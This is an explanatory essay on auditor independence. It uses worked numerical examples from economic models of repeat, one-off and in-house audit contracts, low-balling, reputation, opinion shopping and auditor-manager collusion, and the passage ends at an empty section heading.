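# Auditor independence: how repeat, one-off and in-house audit arrangements affect what auditors report

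## What makes an auditor independent, and what forms can an audit contract take?

In an audit, an auditor examines an organisation's records or conduct and reports how far they meet a set of criteria. The organisation is called the auditee. The client, who hires the auditor, may be the auditee itself, a company that buys the auditee's goods, or a regulator. Auditors examine company accounts, factory conditions and, more recently, the developers of AI systems. People who rely on an audit report usually cannot inspect the auditee themselves, and they cannot easily check the auditor's work either. They therefore care about auditor independence, meaning the auditor's freedom from pressures and loyalties that would distort the report. Much of that freedom depends on the auditor's contract.

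Suppose a clothing brand will buy from a garment factory only if the factory produces a satisfactory audit. The factory hires and pays the audit firm. While touring the building, the auditor finds cartons blocking an emergency exit. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) notes that practices such as blocking exits harm workers and can badly damage a brand when the press exposes them. The factory's manager would prefer that the report omit the blocked exit, because the brand might take its orders elsewhere. The auditor can report it and perhaps lose next year's work, or leave it out and keep the client happy. This choice doesn't depend on the auditor's skill, since the auditor has already found the problem.

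### Detection and reporting

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, built this two-step structure into a definition of audit quality in 1981. Quality in her sense is a joint probability: the chance, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will discover a breach in a company's accounting system and will also report it. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote the definition while calling parts of her reasoning vague. It has lasted all the same, and Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count it as one of the two most cited. Written out, it is a product:

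Audit quality = P(auditor detects the fault) × P(auditor reports the fault, having detected it)

Because the two terms multiply, a contract can raise one but lower the other enough to leave the reader of the report worse off. In an invented example, an auditor who is new to the factory has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the blocked exit and a 90 per cent chance of reporting it once noticed, which gives 54 per cent overall. An auditor who has visited for years knows where the cartons pile up before a large shipment, and so has an 80 per cent chance of noticing. But this auditor has grown friendly with the manager, and the chance of reporting falls to 60 per cent, which gives 48 per cent overall. The chance of reporting would have to rise above 67.5 per cent for the familiar auditor to do better than the new one.

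Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2019) write in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* that hiring the same firm repeatedly to audit a company's accounts may compromise the firm's independence, although its familiarity with the company may improve its work. Sophisticated investors probably know about both effects, but they would need a great deal of information about the company to weigh them in a particular case.

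DeAngelo's definition counts missed or suppressed faults against an auditor but not false alarms, so an auditor who reported a blocked exit at every factory would score perfectly on blocked exits. Palmarozzo instead defines a high-quality audit as one that yields comprehensive and accurate information, which covers errors in both directions but is harder to reduce to a single number. DeAngelo's phrase "as the market assesses it" makes quality depend partly on what outsiders believe about the auditor, an issue the law on independence has also had to address.

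### Independence in fact and in appearance

When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised its rules for auditors in 2000, it described independence as a mental state of objectivity and lack of bias. An auditor in that state is independent in fact. Because outsiders can generally judge a state of mind only from external circumstances, the rule also requires independence in appearance. An auditor lacks this if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not exercise impartial judgement.

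The word "appearance" is slightly misleading, because the imagined observer is well informed. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds members of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, uses a similar observer, a "reasonable and informed third party" who need not be an accountant. This person weighs the facts that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know, not rumour or suspicion.

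An auditor can pass either test and fail the other. If the auditor's sister managed the garment factory, the auditor might still report the exit and so be independent in fact, but no sensible reader would rely on the report. An auditor with no visible tie to the factory might keep quiet for a reason outsiders can't see, such as a dislike of confrontation. The appearance of independence matters even when the report is honest because, as the SEC said when it amended its rules in 2020, investors will have less confidence in a report if they do not perceive the auditor as independent.

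Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, explains in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* how SEC staff apply the test. They ask whether the circumstances give the auditor and the audited company a mutual or conflicting interest, and whether the auditor would be checking its own work or acting as the company's manager, employee or advocate. The SEC also prohibits a list of specific arrangements, but Munter warns firms against treating it as a checklist, since an arrangement not on the list can still fail the general test.

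### First-, second- and third-party auditors

Outside financial auditing, people often judge independence more crudely, by who employs the auditor. A first-party auditor works for the auditee, as a factory's own safety inspector does. A second-party auditor works for one of the auditee's business partners, such as a brand that sends its own staff to a supplier's factory or a franchisor that sends inspectors to a franchisee. A third-party auditor works for a separate organisation whose main business is auditing. First-party auditors have the least formal separation from the auditee, and many practitioners regard third-party auditors as the best guarantee of an honest report.

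International standards use the same labels a little differently. In a draft revision of its auditing guidelines, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) classes internal audits as first-party and audits of an organisation's external providers as second-party. Under the ISO definitions that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, other people acting on a customer's behalf can also conduct second-party audits, and both certification bodies and government agencies can conduct third-party audits. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) likewise notes that outside consultants can perform a first-party audit if they act for the organisation itself. So when a brand hires an audit firm to inspect a factory, the visit is a second-party audit in ISO's terms, but Palmarozzo calls the people who carry it out third-party auditors. ISO classifies audits by whose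 interest they serve, while Palmarozzo classifies auditors by who employs them. Knowing the employer is more useful for judging what an auditor will report, because the employer pays the auditor's salary and can dismiss them.

Companies cannot always choose among the three. The law requires outside auditors to certify companies' financial statements, but a brand that audits its suppliers can send its own staff, hire outside firms, or use both in the same market.

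### Shilling and shirking

A report may fail to mention a blocked exit because the auditor saw it and left it out, or because the auditor skipped that floor to catch an earlier flight. Palmarozzo calls the first shilling, which means covering up an auditee's wrongdoing so as to mislead others into doing business with it. The second is shirking, which means cutting corners to save effort or cost. Shilling lowers the probability of reporting a problem, while shirking lowers the probability of detecting it. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez draw nearly the same distinction between an auditor who shirks and one who colludes with management, but they use "audit quality" only for shirking and "auditor independence" for collusion. DeAngelo's definition of quality covers both.

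Readers can't easily tell the two apart, because the auditor reports nothing in either case. The two can also overlap. An auditor who suspects that the exit is blocked and chooses not to check saves effort and also does the manager a favour.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Separating the auditor from the auditee removes some of the reasons to shill, but it does not make the auditor work harder. Palmarozzo argues that it may do the opposite, because a more distant auditor can more easily get away with careless work. A brand that hires an outside firm on another continent cannot watch the work. If it sends its own employee, it has more control over how the employee spends the day, but outsiders may wonder whether the brand wanted the truth.

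### Five choices in an audit contract

Terms such as "external", "in-house" and "third-party" each bundle together several decisions that a client or a regulator could make separately.

The first decision is who selects the auditor. An auditor who hopes for more work has reason to please whoever makes that decision, and an auditee that selects its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

The party that chooses the auditor need not be the one that pays. A brand could choose the auditor and send the bill to the factory, or a regulator could choose and every company in the industry could contribute to the cost. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes an experiment in which the researchers treated whether the supplier chose the auditor and whether it paid the auditor as separate questions. In financial auditing, the same party usually does both. The Cohen Commission,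 an inquiry into auditors' responsibilities for the US accounting profession, said in 1978 that complete independence is impossible in practice while the client both hires and pays the auditor. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, cite that view and call the underlying condition economic fee dependence.

An audit contract can secure full disclosure to the client while leaving workers uninformed. For example, an auditor may describe a blocked exit in full to the factory's manager and to nobody else. Professional duty can require this confidentiality. Under the ICAEW code, an accountant may not disclose confidential information learned through the work, even after the engagement ends, unless the client or another person with authority permits it, or the accountant has a legal or professional duty or right to disclose it. Palmarozzo notes that the work of factory auditors is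 almost always confidential, whereas financial auditors must publicly correct their mistakes.

The power to end the engagement is easy to overlook because it often sits with the party that appointed the auditor, as when a regulator appoints an auditor whom only the regulator can remove. But another party can hold it. A brand might appoint the auditor, for example, while the factory can in practice refuse entry. Simunic and Stein explain that this power gives leverage because an incumbent auditor that expects to profit from later years loses that expected surplus, which economists call a quasi-rent, if the client unexpectedly goes elsewhere.

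Finally, audit contracts differ in duration. The engagement may be a single visit, a fixed term of several years, or a series of annual contracts that both sides expect to continue. Economists call a contract arm's-length if the parties are separate and expect no special treatment or further business, and relational if both sides keep to informal understandings because they value their future dealings. A five-year appointment protects the auditor very little if the auditee can cancel it at a month's notice. If nobody can cancel it without cause, it protects the auditor a good deal, but it also protects an auditor who has stopped trying. Replacing the individual in charge differs from replacing the firm, since a new inspector from the same firm brings the firm's training and habits.

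The common arrangements combine the five choices roughly as follows. The two rows for outside firms assume that the auditee is the client, as in the audit of company accounts.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who can end it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the auditee | Auditee | Auditee | Auditee's management or board | Auditee | Open-ended |
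| Long-term outside firm | Auditee | Auditee | Auditee, and often investors or buyers | Auditee | Years, often by renewal |
| One-off outside firm | Auditee | Auditee | Auditee, and anyone to whom it shows the report | Ends on completion | One audit |
| Buyer's own auditor | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Open-ended employment, repeated visits |
| Auditor assigned by a regulator | Regulator | Auditee, industry levy or public funds | Regulator, sometimes also the auditee | Regulator | One audit or a fixed term |

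Almost any cell could change without changing the arrangement's name. Palmarozzo studied a large retailer, under the pseudonym RetailBrand, that monitors its suppliers with both its own employees and outside audit firms. In both cases, RetailBrand selects the auditor, pays for the audit and requires the same process and scope. Its outside firms are "third-party auditors", as is the firm hired by the garment factory, but their client is the retailer, whose interest in the blocked exit differs from the factory's.

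### Independent from whom?

The SEC's rule, as Munter quotes it, covers whether an accountant is independent "with respect to an audit client", which in accountants' usage means the company whose accounts the auditor examines. When there are only two parties, this qualification hardly needs stating. Supply chains have at least three, so calling an auditor "independent" can mislead if the report doesn't say of whom.

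A brand's employee who inspects a garment factory is independent of the factory, which neither pays the employee nor can dismiss them. An outside firm that the factory chose and pays depends on the factory, so the brand's employee has the better claim to independence in the sense that matters to the brand. Even a first-party auditor, who works for the organization being audited, can be independent of some people within it. Under ISO's definitions, an auditor can demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity under audit. The factory's own inspector may therefore be independent of the warehouse supervisor whose work is being audited, but not of the factory's owner.

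Whom an auditor should be independent of depends on who is reading the audit. Palmarozzo points out that brands audit suppliers both to learn what is going on and to satisfy activists, consumers and shareholders that someone is checking, and that these purposes conflict. A brand that wants to learn what is going on has every reason to want candour from its employees. But a brand may also gain, at least for a while, from a supplier that produces quickly and cheaply by ignoring safety rules. A shopper or factory worker who reads the audit would then want the auditor to be independent of the brand as well as the supplier. Hiring an outside firm does not ensure this if the brand selects and pays the firm.

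Independence can be assessed for the local office as well as for the whole audit firm. A fee that is a tiny part of an international firm's income may be a large part of one local office's. Reynolds and Francis observe that in the large accounting firms the local office agrees the contract, runs the audit and issues the report, so the pressure to keep a client falls on the people who decide what to write.

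## How does the prospect of repeat business change what an auditor reports?

An auditor who expects to keep a client for years has something to lose by displeasing it. Two 1981 papers by DeAngelo explain where that stake comes from and why it need not make the auditor dishonest. Both concern outside audits of company accounts, in which the audited company is also the client and can replace the auditor.

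### How an incumbent comes to earn a surplus

An auditor new to a company has to learn how it keeps its books and where errors are likely. According to Simunic and Stein, DeAngelo assumed that audits of the same company become cheaper as the auditor learns. Changing auditor also takes up staff time at the company, because employees must explain the business to the newcomer. *Evidence on switching costs (and implications for barriers to entry)*, a working paper from a UK Competition Commission inquiry into the audits of large companies, collected accounts from directors, many of whom said that running a tender was fairly straightforward and that educating the new auditor was the time-consuming part. However, of 33 large companies that had changed auditor in the previous five years, most reported no material effect on their internal costs. Still, audit firms know that the burden can deter a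 client. Ernst & Young's internal guidance advised partners whose client planned a tender to stress how much staff time it would absorb.

These costs protect the incumbent from cheaper rivals. In an invented example, an auditor who already knows the company can carry out this year's audit for 500. A newcomer would spend 730, because learning about the company costs 230, and switching would cost the company 100 in staff time. If the incumbent charges 530, a rival must bid 430 to match that price, because the company would also bear the 100 cost of switching. The incumbent's quasi-rent is the 30 a year it earns above the costs it would avoid by losing the client. If the quasi-rent continues indefinitely and the auditor discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, it is worth 30 ÷ 0.10 = 300 today.

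A rival that bids 430 for work costing 730 loses 300 in the first year, but it gains a relationship worth 300 from then on. Competition pushes bids down to the point where the early loss exactly offsets the later profit. Charging less than cost for a first audit in this way is low-balling. If K is the newcomer's start-up cost, S the company's switching cost and r the discount rate, the same reasoning gives:

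Yearly quasi-rent = (K + S) × r ÷ (1 + r)

With K + S at 330 and r at 0.10, the formula gives a quasi-rent of 30. The quasi-rent rises with either cost, so, other things equal, the auditor of a large multinational has more to lose than the auditor of a shop.

Simunic and Stein complained that nobody had shown the learning curve to be significant in real audits, but low-balling may not depend on a learning curve. *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* describes a model, tested in laboratory markets, in which low-balling and impaired independence both arise because audits differ in cost and quality, without any outside cost of changing auditor.

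### Why the low first fee is not itself the threat

The initial loss from low-balling does not itself give an auditor a reason to go easy on a client. By the second year the 300 is gone whatever the auditor writes, and only the future 30 a year depends on keeping the client. An auditor that had won the client without taking a loss would have exactly as much at stake. Regulators have often feared that an auditor who took a loss to win a client will go easy on it to earn the money back. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, also object that sunk costs should not affect a rational auditor's later decisions.

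A rule against low-balling could therefore make auditors less independent. Suppose the law required every auditor to charge at least its full cost for a first audit. The company in the example would then have to pay 730 plus 100 to change auditor, so the incumbent could raise its fee from 530 to almost 830. Its quasi-rent would grow from 30 a year to nearly 330, giving it much more reason to keep the client happy. China's finance ministry issued rules against first-year discounts in 2010, and the European Commission suggested in 2011 that appointing auditors for fixed periods might address them. A fixed term is more promising because it limits how long the quasi-rent can last.

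Low initial fees may still lead auditors to skip procedures to stay within a tight budget. Regulators have also raised this concern.

It remains unclear how common low-balling is. Barua and colleagues surveyed 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, of which 27 reported significantly lower fees in the year of a change of auditor. They argue that most of this discount is measurement error. US companies must disclose what they paid the new auditor that year but not what they paid the old one, and the new auditor has often worked for only part of the year. In their own sample of 46,970 company-years, including 3,102 first-year audits, they found no discount in the new auditor's first full year. After they adjusted for the date of appointment, fees in the year of the change were higher than usual. They also found no link between discounted first-year fees and poor audits.

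These results weaken the usual evidence for low-balling but don't refute DeAngelo, because she defines low-balling by comparing the first fee with the auditor's cost, whereas the results rest on a comparison with a normal fee. If changing auditor cost the company nothing and learning about the company cost the new auditor 330, the new auditor would spend 830 on the first audit and charge 530, the same as in every later year. The auditor would lose 300 in the hope of future business, but a researcher would see no discount. First fees above the normal level are harder to fit into her model, and may mean that some new auditors face little competition. Chan (1999), in *“Low-Balling” and Efficiency in a Two-Period Specialization Model of Auditing Competition*, lets audit firms specialise. Each firm then has some market power over the clients nearest its specialism, so low-balling need not occur.

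### Other clients as a bond

Taken alone, the quasi-rent from a client gives the auditor a reason to stay quiet. But DeAngelo argued that most auditors also earn quasi-rents from other clients. Those clients may leave if a cover-up comes to light, because an audit is worth little to a company once investors stop believing the auditor. The risk of losing those profits gives the auditor a reason to report honestly. In her second paper, *Auditor size and audit quality*, she concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, since they have more clients and rely less on any one of them.

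The argument comes down to a comparison of two expected losses. A self-interested auditor who has found a fault will report it if:

Added chance of dismissal × value of the relationship < chance of exposure × loss on exposure

The left side is the expected cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of silence. The word "added" matters because a client may leave even after a clean report. If the chance of leaving is 10 per cent after a clean report and 60 per cent otherwise, reporting adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing the client.

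If the relationship is worth 300 and reporting adds 50 percentage points to the chance of dismissal, reporting costs the auditor 150 on average. Suppose that silence carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, and that an exposed auditor would lose all its other clients, each also worth 300. With nine other clients, the expected loss from silence is 5 per cent of 2,700, or 135, so silence costs less than reporting. The two costs are equal with ten other clients. With nineteen, the expected loss from silence is 5 per cent of 5,700, or 285, so reporting costs less.

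When every client is worth the same, the size of that value doesn't affect whether the auditor reports a fault. Doubling all its fees and costs would double both what it stands to lose by reporting and what it stands to lose by staying silent. A single large client changes this. If the auditor has nineteen clients worth 300 each and finds a fault at a twentieth worth 3,000, reporting costs 1,500 and silence still costs only 5 per cent of 5,700, or 285. The same auditor would report a fault at any of the nineteen, where reporting costs 150 and silence costs 5 per cent of 8,400, or 420. An auditor's strictness with most of its clients is therefore poor evidence of how it treats the biggest. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, accordingly treats the spread of an auditor's fee income across clients as the key part of its private incentive to do good work.

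That income looks more widely spread across a whole firm than within a single office. Reynolds and Francis calculated from US data for 1996 that the largest client of each of the five biggest accounting firms made up less than 0.2 per cent of the sales that the firm audited. Within a local office, the average client made up about 8 per cent. If profits follow the same proportions and reporting again adds a 50 per cent chance of dismissal, a chance of exposure of about 0.1 per cent is enough for the whole firm to report honestly on its largest client. For an office that stands to lose only its own clients, the chance must exceed 4.3 per cent. Some of the damage does seem to be local. Wilson and Grimlund, cited by Reynolds and Francis, found that offices responsible for audits the SEC considered deficient had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the same firm's other offices.

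The bond also depends on what the other clients want. A company that needs investors to trust its accounts will avoid a disgraced auditor, but a company that only needs a signature may not care, and one with something to hide may even prefer such an auditor. Simunic and Stein also found the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a fault, as opposed to reporting it, very vague. An auditor with much to lose has good reason not to hide a fault it has found, but if outsiders would blame it less for missing a fault than for hiding one, it might also protect itself by not looking too closely.

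### How exposure and legal liability change the sum

The result in the example depends heavily on the 5 per cent chance of exposure. The table varies that chance and keeps the cost of reporting at 150.

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss from silence, nine other clients | Expected loss from silence, nineteen other clients | Fewest other clients at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 57 | 51 |
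| 5% | 135 | 285 | 11 |
| 10% | 270 | 570 | 6 |
| 20% | 540 | 1,140 | 3 |

If the chance of catching a dishonest auditor is 10 per cent, the auditor with nine other clients reports the fault, even though the client chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it. At 1 per cent, even the auditor with nineteen other clients stays silent. Improving the chance of detection may therefore help readers who want honest reports as much as changing who hires the auditor.

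If the auditor is also legally liable to investors, the right side of the condition becomes the chance of exposure multiplied by the sum of the lost business and the damages. The auditor with nine other clients and a 5 per cent chance of exposure will report if it expects to owe more than 300 in damages when exposed. At a 1 per cent chance, the damages would have to exceed 12,300, which is more than four times the value of all its other clients and perhaps more than it could pay.

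Auditors of the largest companies can face very large legal claims. Reynolds and Francis estimated that the claim in a lawsuit over a 10 per cent fall in General Motors' market value would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five biggest accounting firms. Rothenberg notes that auditors in some jurisdictions outside the United States face virtually no legal liability, and researchers have suggested that concern for reputation is what mainly motivates them.

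Legal liability may turn low-balling into a safeguard. Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, modelled a company's owner, its manager and an auditor to whom the manager can offer a side payment for a misleading report. Rick Antle's *Auditor Independence* (1984) had earlier treated the auditor as a self-interested party who might collude with the manager, where other writers had assumed that auditors were honest. Lee and Gu found that low-balling and legal liability together form an efficient arrangement. This makes sense if the owner controls renewal, because a low first fee followed by profitable years postpones much of the auditor's reward, and an owner who discovers a cover-up can cancel the rest. If the manager controls renewal, the postponed reward instead gives the auditor a reason to help with the cover-up.

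### When the threat of dismissal has force

So far the example has taken the 50 per cent added chance of dismissal as given. But a company gains nothing by dismissing an auditor if the next one will report the same fault. *Audit Pricing and Independence* (Magee and Tseng, 1990) examines how audit pricing relates to independence, and much of that relation depends on whether auditors agree. If a company has recorded sales that never took place, any competent successor who found them would object, so a threat to change auditor is mostly bluff, however large the incumbent's quasi-rent. But competent auditors can honestly differ over how much to set aside for customers who may not pay, so the company may well find one who accepts its figure. The quasi-rent therefore threatens independence most in matters of judgement, where outsiders also find it hardest to prove that the auditor gave way.

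Before changing auditors, a client also needs some idea of the next auditor's views, because the new auditor may take a less favourable view of its accounting than the old one did. The Competition Commission's working paper lists this risk among the costs of switching. The investment company BlackRock told the inquiry that it would also treat frequent changes of auditor as a problem, particularly if the finance chief kept changing too. Both considerations protect an auditor who is inclined to report unfavourable findings from being replaced.

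A client can reduce its uncertainty by asking several auditors about the disputed point before it appoints one, which accountants call opinion shopping. If one auditor in five would accept the company's figure, a company that picks an auditor without asking first has a 20 per cent chance of getting its way. If it asks three at random, the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. With ten it is 89 per cent. The client gets a lenient opinion through its choice of auditor, even though no auditor changes its judgement to win the work or protect its quasi-rents. A large bond won't prevent this, because an auditor who sincerely believes the figure sees nothing to report.

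### What a true one-off contract changes

When an auditor is hired for a single job with no prospect of further work, the left side of the reporting condition is zero. The auditor loses nothing by displeasing the manager, so even a small chance of exposure makes reporting the better choice, provided exposure would harm the auditor. An auditor with no other clients, no reputation and no legal liability gains nothing by honesty either, so only conscience or professional pride will decide what it reports.

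One-off auditors also cost more and know less about the company. In the numerical example, a company that changed auditor every year could expect to pay the first-year cost of 730 each time, while a continuing client pays 530. The head of one company's audit committee, himself a former partner in an audit firm, told the Competition Commission's inquiry that first-year audits were "scary" because the auditors knew so little about the company and its management. In the example of the blocked factory exit, a one-off auditor that reports everything it finds does better than the familiar auditor only if it notices more than 48 per cent of faults. That rate seems easy to reach for faults like a blocked exit, but hard to reach for a fraud spread across several subsidiaries.

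Auditors can also put in less effort when they expect no future business from a client. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) studied the last years before companies replaced their auditors, when an auditor has little left to gain from the client. The departing auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. This fits the prediction that auditors report more freely when they have no future with the client. But the companies were also more likely to have to correct their accounts later, which Aier and colleagues take as a sign that the auditors put less effort and fewer resources into their final audits. A company about to part with its auditor may be in unusual trouble, which could explain some of both results.

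Few audit contracts are entirely one-off. An audit firm may also hope to sell the company consulting after the audit ends. When the SEC revised its rules in 2000, it worried that firms were using audits as "loss leaders" for more lucrative consulting contracts. Suppose an auditor on a single engagement has a 40 per cent chance of winning consulting work that would bring a profit of 400, and will lose that chance if it reports a fault. Reporting then costs it 160 in expected profit, slightly more than the 150 at stake for the auditor who hoped for decades of renewals. The company might also belong to a group with twenty other subsidiaries to audit, or its managers might talk to managers elsewhere who are looking for an auditor. The left side of the condition should therefore include all the future profit that an unwelcome report would put at risk, whichever client it would come from.

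One-off contracts do not stop opinion shopping either. If the auditee selects the auditor, it can look for one likely to give a favorable opinion before every audit.

### Why an auditor who has stayed silent may keep doing so

In DeAngelo's account, concern for reputation encourages auditors to report honestly. Corona and Randhawa (2010), in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, show that it can also encourage misreporting. They model a manager and an auditor who deal with each other over two periods while participants in the audit market form an opinion of the auditor. The auditor cares only about its reputation, yet it sometimes misreports, and a calculating manager can lead it to do so. Renewal fees and side payments therefore cannot explain the misreporting.

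An auditor that reports a long-running fault may be asked why it did not report it earlier, and this can keep it silent. Using the earlier numbers, suppose an auditor with nineteen other clients finds a small misstatement that anyone else has only a 2 per cent chance of noticing. Silence costs 2 per cent of 5,700, or 114, against 150 for reporting, so the auditor stays silent. By the next year the misstatement has grown and the chance of exposure has risen to 5 per cent. A new auditor would report it, since silence now costs 285. But if the existing auditor reports it, readers may go back to last year's accounts. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they will work out what the auditor knew, reporting costs the original 150 plus 10 per cent of 5,700, or 720. The auditor therefore stays silent until the chance of exposure passes about 12.6 per cent, by which time the misstatement may be very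 large.

A bigger bond makes this worse. An auditor with more clients to lose has more reason to report a misstatement at first, but also more reason to keep hiding one it has failed to report. An auditor that honestly missed the misstatement in the first year faces much the same choice in the second, because outsiders can't easily tell an oversight from a cover-up.

INFORMS, which publishes the journal in which the paper appeared, linked the research to Enron in a 2010 press release, *Lingering Lessons of Enron Fiasco*. The release presents the research as showing how concern for reputation can lead auditors to conceal irregularities like those that brought down the energy company and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The research is a theoretical model, so it can show that such concealment would be rational under certain conditions, but not that it happened at Andersen. It does suggest that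 a new auditor has an advantage unrelated to fees or friendship, because it can report an old fault without having to explain why it didn't do so earlier.

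## When should an auditor be an employee, a long-term partner or an outsider?

An auditee that hires its own auditor can threaten to switch to another one. If a clothing brand hires the auditor instead, the factory can't make that threat, but its manager can still offer the auditor something for leaving a blocked exit out of the report. Whether the auditor accepts depends on how the brand rewards honest reporting and how far the auditor can trust the manager to keep the deal. Both may depend on whether the brand uses its own staff, a regular outside firm or a new firm each time.

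### The price of an honest report

The French economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. In the working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), he argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the flow of information up the hierarchy.

In the model, a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor monitors the agent for the principal. In an audit, they correspond to the client, the auditee's manager and the auditor. Output depends on the agent's effort and on conditions that the agent knows and the principal does not. When conditions are good, the agent can meet an ordinary target with little effort and blame bad conditions for not doing better. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions. If the principal saw proof that they were good, the agent could no longer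 get by with so little effort, so the agent will pay the supervisor to suppress it.

Tirole assumes that the supervisor dislikes risk and can hide evidence but can't forge it. He also assumes that a side deal between supervisor and agent is as binding as an enforceable contract. The principal knows they may collude and sets the supervisor's rewards in advance.

The same reasoning covers the blocked exit. Suppose the auditor has a photograph of it. Let D be what the manager would lose if the client saw the photograph, so D is also the most the manager would give up to suppress it. Let k be the share of that sum that reaches the auditor as a real benefit. The auditor can then gain at most k × D by staying silent. If the client pays a reward R for the evidence, and an indifferent auditor tells the truth, the client prevents collusion when:

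R ≥ k × D

The share k is usually below one because bribes are awkward to deliver. Cash leaves traces, a favour in kind may be worth less to the auditor than what the manager gives up to provide it, and either side may break its word. Tirole's 1986 model has no such fixed loss, but he added it in a 1992 version.

Suppose that suppressing the photograph is worth 100 to the manager. An auditor who will never return has little use for promises of later favours, so the manager must offer something that can be safely handed over that day. If only 30 per cent of the value can reach the auditor this way, a reward of 30 for reporting the photograph is enough. An auditor who comes every year can be repaid over time, perhaps with a job for a cousin or recommendations to other factories, and has reason to expect the manager to follow through. If 80 per cent can reach this auditor, the reward must be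 80, even though the photograph, the manager's loss and the auditor's character are the same.

If learning about the exit is worth 60 to the client, it will pay 30 for the photograph but not 80. If the photograph costs 80, the client may prefer to replace the auditor or even tolerate some collusion. Bizzotto and De Chiara (2022), in *Frequent audits and honest audits*, studied a regulator with a limited budget and found that more frequent audits require larger rewards to keep the auditor honest. Such a regulator may have to choose between auditing often and keeping the auditor honest.

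### What the reward leaves out

The client pays the reward of 80 only when evidence turns up, so if that happens in one audit in ten, the reward costs 8 per audit on average. The client could recover the 8 by cutting the auditor's basic fee if the auditor didn't mind an uncertain income, but the supervisor in Tirole's model does mind and wants extra pay for bearing the risk. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), this conflict between deterring collusion and insuring the supervisor can explain why side deals lose value. If so, the loss varies with the sum at stake, and the 30 per cent in the example might not hold for a much larger bribe.

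The cost also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, the supervisor monitors the agent's effort, whereas Tirole's supervisor looks for facts about conditions. Kessler finds that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. The difference may arise because the agent chooses effort but not conditions. A manager who knows that the auditor will earn 80 for a photograph of a blocked exit may keep the exit clear, and then the client never pays. If the auditor is looking for something the manager can't change, such as the true capacity of the machines, the auditor will keep finding evidence and the client will keep paying.

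Both results depend on evidence that nobody can fake. A photograph nearly meets that standard, but an auditor's opinion that the workers seemed frightened does not. A reward of 80 for each adverse opinion would give the auditor a reason to invent them. Partly for this reason, professional rules generally forbid accountants to charge audit fees that depend on the findings. In real audits, the reward is more often a promotion, a renewed contract or a good reference, and the client seldom promises these in writing.

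The manager can also pay the auditor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervising to Tirole's model. Suppose that inspecting the exits costs the auditor 2 in effort and turns up evidence one time in ten. Before the visit, when neither side knows what the auditor would find, the manager will give up at most 10 to prevent the inspection, of which 8 reaches the auditor. With a reward of 80, an auditor who inspects and reports honestly expects to receive 8, less the 2 in effort, and so does better by taking the manager's money. The reward must rise to 100 to prevent this. In general, the client has to increase the reward by the cost of looking divided by the chance of finding something. This increase is small if looking takes little effort and often turns up evidence, which fits the paper's finding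 that the client can then ignore this kind of collusion.

### Checking an inside auditor with an outside one

A client can also discourage an auditor from staying silent about problems by sending a second auditor. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) modelled shareholders who use auditors' reports to decide how to treat a manager with private information. Audits in the model are imperfect. An internal auditor costs nothing but may collude, while an external auditor costs money but never colludes. The internal auditor works inside the company under audit but is supposed to serve its shareholders. Kofman and Lawarree show that shareholders may do best to rely on the internal auditor and add external audits at random.

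A simplified version shows why. Take the familiar auditor, for whom 80 per cent of a favour gets through, and suppose the client follows some clean reports with an external audit that never misses a fault. Let q be the share of clean reports it checks. The manager now escapes the loss of 100 only when no check follows, so he will offer at most 100 × (1 − q). If a check exposes the auditor, the auditor loses a job worth 200. The most that the auditor can gain from silence is:

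80 × (1 − q) − 200 × q = 80 − 280q

If the client orders an external audit of two in seven clean reports, this gain is zero and the auditor needs no reward. When one audit in ten finds evidence, nine reports in ten are clean, so an external audit that costs 20 adds about 5 to the average cost of an audit. The reward alone would add 8, and it is cheaper only if each external audit costs more than about 31. The client must also keep secret which reports it will check, because an auditor who knew could collude on the rest.

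Kofman and Lawarree also found that harsh penalties can encourage bribery. If the manager stands to lose 200 instead of 100, he has more reason to keep the exit clear, but also more reason to pay for silence. The familiar auditor then needs a reward of 160. They therefore conclude that shareholders should not impose the greatest possible deterrent, even if audits are free and punishments have no limit. In their model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

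External auditors can collude, although it is convenient to assume that they never do. *The Auditor and the Firm* (2005) starts from corporate scandals in which companies cheated their investors, often with help from external auditors. A safer reading is that the outsider should have a low k, which may not be true of an outside firm that the manager chooses or that has done the audits for a decade. Suzuki (2025), in *Collusion, shading, internal and external auditing in the simple hierarchical agency*, compares internal and external auditors by their accuracy, their fixed cost and how easily they collude. He also includes "shading", the contract-theory term for doing no more than the contract requires when one feels short-changed. The client might then want an internal auditor, an external one or both.

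### When the client cannot promise to audit

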